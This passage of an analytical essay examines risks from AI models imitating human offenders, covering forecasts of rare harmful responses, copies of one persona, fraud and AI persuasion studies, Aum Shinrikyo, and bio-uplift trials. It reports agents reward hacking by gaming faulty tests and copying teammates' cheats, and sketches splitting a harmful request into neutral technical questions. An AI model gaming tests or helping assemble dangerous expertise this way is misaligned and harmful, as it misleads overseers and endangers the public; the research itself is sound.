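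Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to estimate such rates from small tests. They work with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to that query shows the behavior in question. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some elicitation probability, and it can be calculated without waiting for the bad response to appear. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of at least one bad response is

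1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be close to 1 even when every individual probability is tiny.

The forecast depends on a regular pattern in how the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the negative logarithm of that probability by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the most effective of 100 queries works with probability e⁻²⁰, about one in 500 million, and the most effective of 1,000 works with probability e⁻¹⁶, about one in 9 million. The negative logarithm has fallen by a fifth, from 20 to 16. If it falls by a fifth with each further tenfold increase, the most effective of 100,000 queries works with probability e⁻¹⁰·², about one in 28,000, and the most effective of a billion has about a one in 66 chance of working.

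Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each. The models included two Claude assistants and their base models. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also generated 100,000 system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation) that assigned the model various jobs and personalities. They then forecast how likely the worst prompt was to make the model choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were off by 0.05 on average.

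The method suits harmful characters that appear by accident, because it assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Someone searching for the worst character does not send typical queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study users who adapt. The billion-query figure in the example is also a large extrapolation, since their longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase.

### A million people or one person a million times

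So far, each run has drawn a person afresh. A system could instead draw one person and run a million copies of them. If offenders have weight *w* and there are *N* runs, the expected number of offenders is *Nw* in both cases. But the probability that every run is an offender is *wᴺ* with fresh draws and *w* with copies. For a million runs and a weight of one in a million, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | A person drawn afresh for each run | Copies of one person |
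|---|---|---|
| At least one offender | 63% | 1 in a million |
| At least 10 offenders | 1 in 9 million | 1 in a million |
| At least 100 offenders | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ | 1 in a million |
| All offenders | 10⁻⁶·⁰⁰⁰·⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in a million |

Running many copies of one imitated person, rather than imitating a new person each time, doesn't change the average harm from offenders who act alone. But it makes harm that requires a hundred people with the same aim much more likely, because a hundred people drawn separately would almost never share that aim by chance.

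A million copies of an offender would still be very unlikely to arise by accident. If a company drew one person each morning and used copies of that person for all the day's work, it would draw an offender about once in 2,700 years. But someone who wants an offender can keep drawing until one turns up and then copy that person. At the price of $10 per million tokens that Denain and colleagues use for GPT-5, a million draws of 1,000 tokens each would cost $10,000, and using a few sentences of well-chosen context to get an offender would cost far less.

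A million runs given the same prompt can still imitate different people, because each run can imitate anyone who might have written that prompt. If the prompt raises the chance of imitating an offender to 99.8%, about 2,000 of the runs will still imitate someone else, who might refuse or warn the victim. To get closer to copies of one person, a user has to duplicate a conversation in which the character is already established, or fine-tune the model. Even then, the copies diverge as they receive different replies.

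Copies of the same person also won't necessarily cooperate. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that if software closely emulating individual human brains could be copied cheaply, evolutionary pressures would favor groups of related copies that are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group would neither need outside helpers nor fear capture. But those pressures take time to work, and copies start out with the original person's character. A million copies of a swindler who cheats his partners may well cheat each other, while copies of a fanatic who would die for a cause seem likely to make better accomplices.

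### When copies see each other's work

The expected number of offenders stays at *Nw* only if one offender's conduct does not influence the other runs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly. Vaid gave AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the faulty test.

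When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat they saw, 34% of agents still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. Some of the increase may have another cause, since agents in a separate experiment also cheated more (14% against none) after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. In the networks, too, the cheating did not last, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

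A colleague's accepted cheat is context that shifts the mixture toward people who would cheat in that situation. Vaid cites research showing that people break rules more readily after seeing others do so, and a faithful imitator would presumably copy this tendency. But the agents were released assistant models, not pure imitators, so training that rewards approved answers could also explain why the word "accepted" was so persuasive. The experiments can't separate the two influences.

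The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a workforce of copies of one model, almost all may therefore follow a bad example or almost none may, whereas a human workforce would include some people who would follow it and some who wouldn't.

### One person's aims with another's skills

More copies do not help an offender who lacks the skill for the crime. Amodei argues that the ability to cause mass destruction and the wish to cause it rarely occur in the same person, and may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. He fears that AI will give that person's ability to a "disturbed loner" who has only the motive.

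Suppose one person in a million has the motive to cause a catastrophe and one in 100,000 has the skill. If the two were independent, one person in 100 billion would have both, so most likely nobody alive would. An AI that imitates people drawn at random would almost never produce such a person. The risk depends more on whether a user can get the AI to combine one person's motive with another's skill.

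Imitators can certainly combine what different people know. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to imitate chess players and found that it sometimes played better than all of them. It reached a rating of about 1500 after training on players rated up to 1000. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, explored how this happens by training small models on text from simulated experts who wrote about fictional facts. They distinguish three mechanisms:

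- **Canceling out errors.** When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts but made different mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. This required always choosing the likeliest answer. When the researchers sampled from the model's exact probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert.
- **Choosing the right expert.** When experts wrote mostly about what they knew, the model was nearly perfect even though each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts.
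- **Combining facts that no single expert knew together.** This was much harder. The model was right 34% of the time, against 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% of the time if it wrote out the intermediate step.

These results weaken the case for a human-level ceiling, at least for knowledge. But they do not mean that a model playing a murderous loner will have a virologist's skills. The model imitates the right expert because experts tend to write about their own subject. If the context describes a loner, the model will imitate what loners write, and a faithful continuation would include the loner's mistakes. To get both the intent and the skill, the user would have to describe someone both murderous and expert, and the model would have to predict what that person would do from very few real examples.

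It is easier for the user to supply the murderous aim and the model to supply the expertise. The user can ask technical questions one at a time in a neutral voice, and the model can answer by imitating a helpful chemist, so no run imitates a villain. This danger is serious, but it comes from imitating experts, and removing every terrorist from the training data would not remove it.

Cohen and Hutter would answer that even a good combination falls short of the worst outcome because, as in their reply about ChaosGPT, no human author knows how to take over the world. They argue that a fictional villain's plan would fail in reality even if the character's actions were carried out through an internet terminal as the author wrote them.

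This reply is convincing for a plan written in one go. It is less convincing for an imitator that uses tools and sees the results, because human offenders also start with bad plans and fix them as they fail. The reply also depends on what a single author knows, but organizations regularly do things that no member could plan alone, such as building an airliner.

Cohen and Hutter could reasonably extend their premise from individuals to groups, since no army or empire has ever gained total control over humanity either. That history is good evidence about groups with human skills and disagreements, but weaker evidence about a group whose members are all copies of one fanatic and can draw on every expert in the training data. A plan that a human could write is enough to cause lesser harms. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Amodei cites, planned the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway and killed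 14 people.

### Honest copies multiply too

If a model imitates people at their natural rates, each additional imitated offender comes with 999,999 imitated people who don't commit that kind of offense, and some of them can look for fraud or fix software. *Just Imitate Humans*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the hopeful possibility that enough imitators, running much faster than people, could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. One commenter doubted that quantity would be enough, because greater scale wouldn't solve some of the problems.

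Amodei gives two reasons not to rely on such a balance. Developers use similar training methods and perhaps only a few base models, so the defending AIs may fail at the same time and in the same way as the ones they are supposed to stop. Some technologies may also favor the attacker so strongly that a few bad copies can do enormous damage despite many good ones. Cold Takes adds that a balance between AI systems wouldn't protect humans if all the systems sided against them, though this again assumes the coordination that faithful imitators would lack.

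Having many copies helps an attacker most clearly when one success is enough. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts will succeed. But attempts by copies of one offender are not independent. If the plan fails because the model has a fact wrong, most of the copies will make the same mistake, and the ten-thousandth attempt will add little. Similarity also hurts defenders, because an attack that works against one is likely to work against others like it.

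Honest agents reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments, provided they spoke up in time. In one experiment without labels marking cheating as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest teammate, and 2 did after two warnings. In another, 82% of agents cheated after a warning if the record marked the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it did not.

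## Imitated manipulators and fraudsters

Lacking a body limits an AI imitator less in fraud and manipulation than in any other serious offense. Swindlers work mostly with words, so an AI that imitates those words well enough is already carrying out most of the crime.

### What human fraudsters already take

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. When it collapsed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, although the clients had lost less than $20 billion of their own money. Courts convicted about fifteen people, including Madoff, so the scheme needed little labor. But it depended on Madoff's reputation and a steady supply of new deposits, and it failed when frightened clients withdrew their money during the financial crisis. An AI imitating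 Madoff could reproduce his letters, but people would have less reason to trust them because the AI has no career on Wall Street.

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia rely on large numbers of workers. In 2023 the UN human rights office estimated that criminal groups might be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to scams that year. Dividing these losses by the number of forced workers gives roughly $80,000 to $170,000 per worker. This figure is rough because the compounds also target other regions and other criminals cause some of the losses.

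Few workers in scam compounds are swindlers by character. Many are trafficking victims whom guards force to imitate swindlers. Fraud on this scale has therefore never depended on natural con artists, so their rarity does little to limit it. The compounds' main constraint was labor. Gangs had to lure, house and guard workers, and find enough who could write in their targets' languages, all in buildings that the police could raid. AI removes most of these constraints, and might even reduce the demand for forced workers. But the gangs still have to move and hide the money. In October 2025, US prosecutors sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin from the alleged head of a Cambodian scam network.

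In the newest official US figures, losses reported by the public to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose 26% in 2025 to $20.877 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Investment fraud was the costliest type, at $8.6 billion. Next were business email compromise ($3 billion), in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment, and fake technical support ($2.1 billion). Together with romance scams and the impersonation of officials, these crimes made up about 74% of reported losses, and all of them consist mainly of persuading someone to pay.

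Many victims of fraud never report it. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimates the true loss at $148.2 billion, about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The federation's separate estimates for cryptocurrency and AI-enabled fraud are also about 7.1 times the reported amounts, so it seems to have applied the same correction for underreporting throughout, which may not suit every kind of fraud.

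The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. The average loss was about $40,000, close to the $39,000 for online fraud in general. These figures suggest that AI played a part in a small share of reported fraud and did not raise the typical loss. However, the FBI warned that the AI figures could be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* notes, and victims often can't tell who or what wrote the messages.

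### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

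The researchers tried to make the human side strong. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group consisted of roughly the most persuasive tenth of 1,154 people who had entered an online persuasion tournament.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead |
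|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment, and its other leads come from all three together. The coaching let debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. It improved their results by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The best individual debater, who was one of those coached, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

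In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence. This result is the closest to fraud because the aim was to get money from a stranger, but the charity was real and the sum was trivial.

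Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This decline is a serious problem for someone who wants to change a country's politics, but it hardly matters to a swindler, who only needs the victim to stay convinced until they have paid.

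### Why imitation alone does not explain the lead

A faithful copy of a champion debater should be about as persuasive as the champion. The AI was more persuasive, so something besides faithful imitation must have contributed.

The AI's speed and volume explain most of its lead. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points. Its checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted almost all the differences in persuasiveness (R² = 0.89).

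People do not write 294 words in under a second, so an AI that imitated their timing and length would not either. The slowed-down AI better shows what such an imitator could do, and it was as good as some of the best human debaters. This fits the human-level ceiling quite well, as long as the ceiling describes persuasion at a human pace. But a user can run the imitator faster or prompt it for longer replies.

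Even the slowed-down AI was not a pure imitator, because all the models were assistants and the researchers had told them to use the strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments. Training after the imitation stage can matter a great deal. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes an earlier study of 19 models in which further training for persuasion mattered more than a model's size. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. The developers probably trained their models on much of the same text, so later training may explain part of that difference too.

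A fraudster may also have to give up the advantage of speed, because someone pretending to be a lonely engineer can't answer every message instantly with a page of facts. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, participants rated it 7.5 points more humanlike, but it was only as persuasive as an expert. That is still enough skill for fraud, since the scam compounds operate with untrained people who are forced to work there.

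### Hidden motives and lies

Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception, such as hiding the attempt to persuade or lying about the facts.

Covert persuasion by AI seems to work badly, at least in politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to shifts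 of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that make people sit through an argument probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to have that conversation. This is a good reason to doubt that a popular assistant with a hidden agenda could quietly change its users' politics. It is less reassuring about con artists, who can bring up investments on the second day instead of waiting for the topic to arise, as the covert chatbot had to. They also hide their motive but eventually have to ask for the money openly, so the open conversation may be a closer comparison than the covert one.

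Lying about the facts works much better. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Some of the AIs argued against the theory, and others argued for it with permission to lie. Both changed people's beliefs substantially, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Compared with participants who heard the truth, those who were misled rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and said they trusted AI more.

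Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar without telling their models to lie. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that it had made things up.

Costello and colleagues could reverse the effects of the lies with a later correction. Arguments against a conspiracy theory also produced more of the very large changes in belief than arguments for it, and had much more influence on what people then wrote in mock social media posts. A simple instruction to give only accurate information made the models far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. But a criminal would leave out that instruction, and a pure imitator has not been trained to refuse.

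Warnings may not help much against AI persuasion, though neither of the two experiments described here involved a thief. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports a related experiment in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy beliefs. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them reduced its effect by an estimated 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from no reduction. The AI was less persuasive when it could not use evidence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), however, found that a brief lesson gave people some protection. The results need not conflict, because a warning that somebody wants to persuade you gives no reason to distrust good evidence.

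### Trials of deceptive messages

Researchers have run only a few trials of fraud itself, and most are small. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers phishing emails, which try to get the recipient to click on a malicious link, though the links in the trial were harmless. Personalized emails written entirely by AI got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic junk mail. With about 25 people in each group, the true rates for the AI and the experts could easily differ by 20 points. Still, both did far better than junk mail, and the AI emails took none of an expert's time to write.

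Gilad Gressel and colleagues studied longer deceptions in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Participants chatted for a week with partners who were either people or language models, without knowing which, and the partners then made a harmless request. Compliance was 46% for the models and 18% for the human operators. The trial had only 22 participants, so the gap depends on a handful of people, and the human operators may have been less skilled than professional swindlers.

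The same researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations. They estimated that 87% of the labor was routine conversation that a model could take over, and found that scam organizations already used language models widely. The estimate supports the earlier point that a model can learn most of a swindler's work from honest people. The FBI's 4% looks low by comparison, but it counts only complaints that mention AI, and victims have no reason to mention that a model translated a message or drafted a reply.

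### Familiar attacks in greater numbers

The best official description of how criminals use AI at scale concerns hackers, whose work involves less talking than fraud does. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post about a rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. The attackers had combined software that security teams use to test their own defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

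*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers exploited, and that the AI tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Compared with human attackers, the AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. It judged that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

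Copies of existing offenders should behave roughly like this. The agents used known methods but had no human limit on working hours. The agency described an attacker that "never needs a break and never gets tired of asking." Known methods can still do much more damage than before, because many organizations had survived only because nobody had taken the time to find their weaknesses. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since automated defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on.

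The pattern may not last. A week later, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, without a planted flaw to find. The most capable systems owe much of their skill to training with rewards, so this result is little evidence about imitators.

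### Attention limits politicians more than swindlers

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion outside experiments, in the American midterm elections and in foreign propaganda, and found very few. If AI is so persuasive, these effects should be visible by now. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that only 1.7% of them replied, and that 10–20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would lead to between 170 and 340 conversations of that length. OpenAI's first report on covert propaganda that used its models described five operations, none of which reached a substantial real audience.

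Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in experiments have already agreed to give their attention, which is the hardest thing to get. Simon makes the same argument and cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is modest because a campaign still has to pay to reach people, even though AI writes the messages for almost nothing.

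Some people also dislike the persuasion attempt itself. In surveys for *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), American and British respondents saw persuasive political outreach as less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom. It also made British respondents less willing to take part in a conversation. The American result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

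This is good evidence against mass political manipulation, which needs a large share of the voters, but the same numbers could make fraud profitable because it needs very few victims. The average investment scam reported to the FBI in 2025 cost about $118,000. If 1,700 of 100,000 people replied to a swindler and one in a hundred of those lost that much, the swindler would take about $2 million. This may be an overestimate, because a scam may get a lower reply rate than the campaign did and people are more likely to report large losses. But even a hundredth of that amount would be about $20,000, which could easily exceed the cost of the messages.

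Total fraud is limited because possible victims have only so much time, attention and money, and running more copies of an AI swindler does not increase the number of possible victims. If a thousand copies write to the same retired teacher, most of them are competing with one another.

### Whether fraud can become a catastrophe

Banks and platforms can act against fraud even when nobody sees through the lie. A bank can delay an unusual transfer, and a messaging service can block an account that writes to thousands of strangers. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, which gives them a strong reason to stop such payments. Cryptocurrency weakens these defenses because nobody can reverse a payment once it has gone through, and according to beSpacific, more than half of reported US losses involve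 it.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) mentions an executive order against cybercrime, fraud and foreign scam centers. The FBI also contacts people who seem to be losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud. Early on, it found that about three-quarters of them did not know they were victims. These warnings come after victims have already lost money, but they can help them keep what is left.

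Growing suspicion would protect people too, but it would also disrupt honest communication. If fraud makes people ignore calls from unknown numbers, they will also miss calls from a hospital, and a small charity's letters may go unanswered. No loss figure includes this harm, which could eventually exceed the thefts. But the harm is partly self-limiting, because fraud becomes less profitable as people stop answering.

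None of this comes close to mass death or the lasting seizure of a state. The Consumer Federation's $148.2 billion is about 0.5% of the annual output of the United States. Losses ten times as large would be an economic disaster and ruin millions of households. Some victims would kill themselves, as some do now. But the harm would consist of a very large number of separate losses, which a society can survive and respond to as they accumulate.

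Fraud probably came closest to catastrophe in Albania in 1997. About two-thirds of the population had put money into pyramid schemes, which owed investors nearly half of the country's annual output. When the schemes collapsed, riots followed, the government fell and about 2,000 people died. In the United States, half of annual output would be roughly a hundred times the Consumer Federation's estimate of annual fraud losses.

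Many copies of a swindler would not easily reproduce the Albanian disaster. The Albanian schemes advertised in public, the government tolerated them for years, and most of the victims learned at about the same time that their savings were gone. A million private swindles spread over a year might take as much money, but the victims would discover their losses at different times. An AI-run scheme that a whole country trusted could cause a sudden collapse like Albania's, but it would need a reputation and permission to operate, and the authorities would have years to notice it.

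## Imitated terrorists and would-be autocrats

A swindler can defraud people mostly with words, but a massacre also takes weapons, and a dictatorship takes people who obey orders. An AI that imitates a terrorist or a would-be autocrat starts out with neither weapons nor followers. Still, human terrorists have killed far more people than swindlers have, and autocrats have killed far more than terrorists. The deadliest terrorist attack in history, on September 11, 2001, killed about 3,000 people, while the famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed roughly 30 million.

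### What Aum Shinrikyo had and what it achieved

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best available test of what a rich and determined group can do when it wants to kill many people. Shoko Asahara started it as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces how Asahara's prophecies changed. He first said his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

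Olson (1999) estimates in *Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide, and cites one leader's figure of about $1.5 billion for its net worth in March 1995. The cult recruited scientists and engineers, most of them young and inexperienced, and built a plant designed to make thousands of kilograms of the nerve agent sarin a year.

In June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who seemed likely to rule against the cult, and killed seven people. Their attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 14 people, including those who died later, and injured about 3,800. The cult's biological weapons apparently never harmed anybody, although *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* counts ten attempts to use them. In Nice in 2016, one man with a rented truck killed 86 people, about four times as many as the two sarin attacks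 combined.

Bleek thinks that if the cult had overcome any of the obstacles that stopped its biological program, another would probably have stopped it. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) summarizes a study by the former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig, whose team interviewed former members. The lead biologist had specialized in viruses, but the work required experience in growing bacteria. Senior members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. The Japanese police were remarkably lax, yet even their occasional attention frightened the cult into suspending its programs several times. Olson adds that shortly before the sarin attack, a member assigned to prepare a toxin attack on a subway station deliberately left out the toxin.

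The death toll was also low partly because of luck. The sarin plant was out of service after an accident, and the cult attacked in a hurry because it had learned that police raids were coming. Olson thinks the immediate aim was to kill as many policemen as possible. The fourteen deaths are therefore a poor guide to what the cult might have done with another year and a working plant.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concludes from the cult's failure that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had claimed. Bleek partly agrees but blames the cult's mistakes as much as the inherent difficulty, and warns that a later group might make fewer. Nobody can say which explanation matters more, because there is only one large case.

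Most terrorists don't try anything so ambitious. The Rajneeshee article cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. The Global Terrorism Index records 7,555 deaths from terrorism worldwide in 2024, about one in 8,000 of all deaths that year. Terrorists rely mainly on guns and bombs, and no terrorist attack has killed as many as 10,000 people.

### The apocalyptic residual

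These figures describe terrorists with the weapons they could get, and the figures might be very different if destructive weapons were easier to get. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Most people would never do it, but some would, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, and a few hundred of them could destroy a few hundred cities.

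Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization, even if doing so would badly harm themselves. He argues that human character and circumstances vary so much that for almost any action, however self-defeating or immoral, some small fraction of people would choose it. Civilization has survived these people because few have had the means to destroy it.

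The expected number of attackers is the number of people who have the means multiplied by the share of them who are willing. Suppose one person in a million is willing. If only 10,000 specialists can build the weapon, the expected number of attackers is 0.01, so there are probably none. If 100 million people can build it, the expected number is 100. The number among specialists may be even lower than 0.01 if, as Amodei argues, ability and willingness rarely go together.

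Bostrom counts an event as the devastation of civilization only if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A weapon could cause this if it were extremely easy to make and moderately destructive, or moderately easy to make and extremely destructive. If a team of five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years without far stronger policing. He regards it as an open question whether any such technology exists.

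Ćirković proposes using deradicalization to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, and mapping in advance which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom sees limited promise in changing people's motives. If 100 people are able and willing to destroy a city, even a program that reforms 90 of them leaves ten. AI imitators add a further difficulty, because reforming an extremist doesn't remove what that person wrote earlier from the training data.

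### What a copy of a terrorist adds

An AI imitating a terrorist or would-be autocrat has the motive but none of the means, and means are already the scarcer of the two. For deliberate misuse, the imitated motive is also redundant, because anyone who calls up a terrorist persona to plan a real attack already wants the attack. The persona helps only if it knows something the user doesn't, and most terrorists know very little. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 with a bomb and guns, advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, as Bleek notes, but no evidence has emerged that he had any. An AI imitating the manifesto would reproduce that advocacy without the means to act on it.

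Aum's lead biologist was a virologist working outside his field, and an AI that imitated him faithfully would repeat his mistakes. The cult would have gained much more from an AI that imitated an honest expert in the right field. The danger in that case comes from combining one person's aims with another's skills. Such an expert might also have told Asahara the truth about his weapons, which his lieutenants did not.

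Asahara himself may be the most dangerous member to imitate. He had no scientific training, but he could persuade educated people to give him their money, move into his compounds and eventually kill for him. He did this with words, which language models handle best. But roughly a dozen members of the inner circle committed the crimes themselves, beginning with smaller ones, and Bleek thinks that already being guilty also made it hard for them to leave. A chatbot could try to draw its recruits into crime in the same gradual way over many months, but it would still need recruits with useful skills, and any of them could go to the police.

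An AI that faithfully imitated Aum's followers would sometimes lose its nerve, as did the member who left the toxin out of the devices, whereas an AI that simply obeyed would have filled them.

### Trials of AI help for novices

Experiments on whether an AI can supply the missing skill have so far given very different results for work at a computer and work in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling the steps for making a virus. A random half could use leading language models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

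Those percentages represent four and five people, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further before failing, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

AI helped much more with tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a 3.4-fold increase, which the often-quoted figure of 4.16 slightly overstates because it is an odds ratio. The only task on which the AI group did no better was one for which both groups received the key scientific paper. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the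 same contrast between digital analysis and physical work.

The UK AI Security Institute reports larger benefits. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan as those with only the internet. The institute also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no success rates for these studies, and heavier users may have succeeded more often because they were more diligent. Hong and colleagues could test for a link between model use and success in only one task, and they found none.

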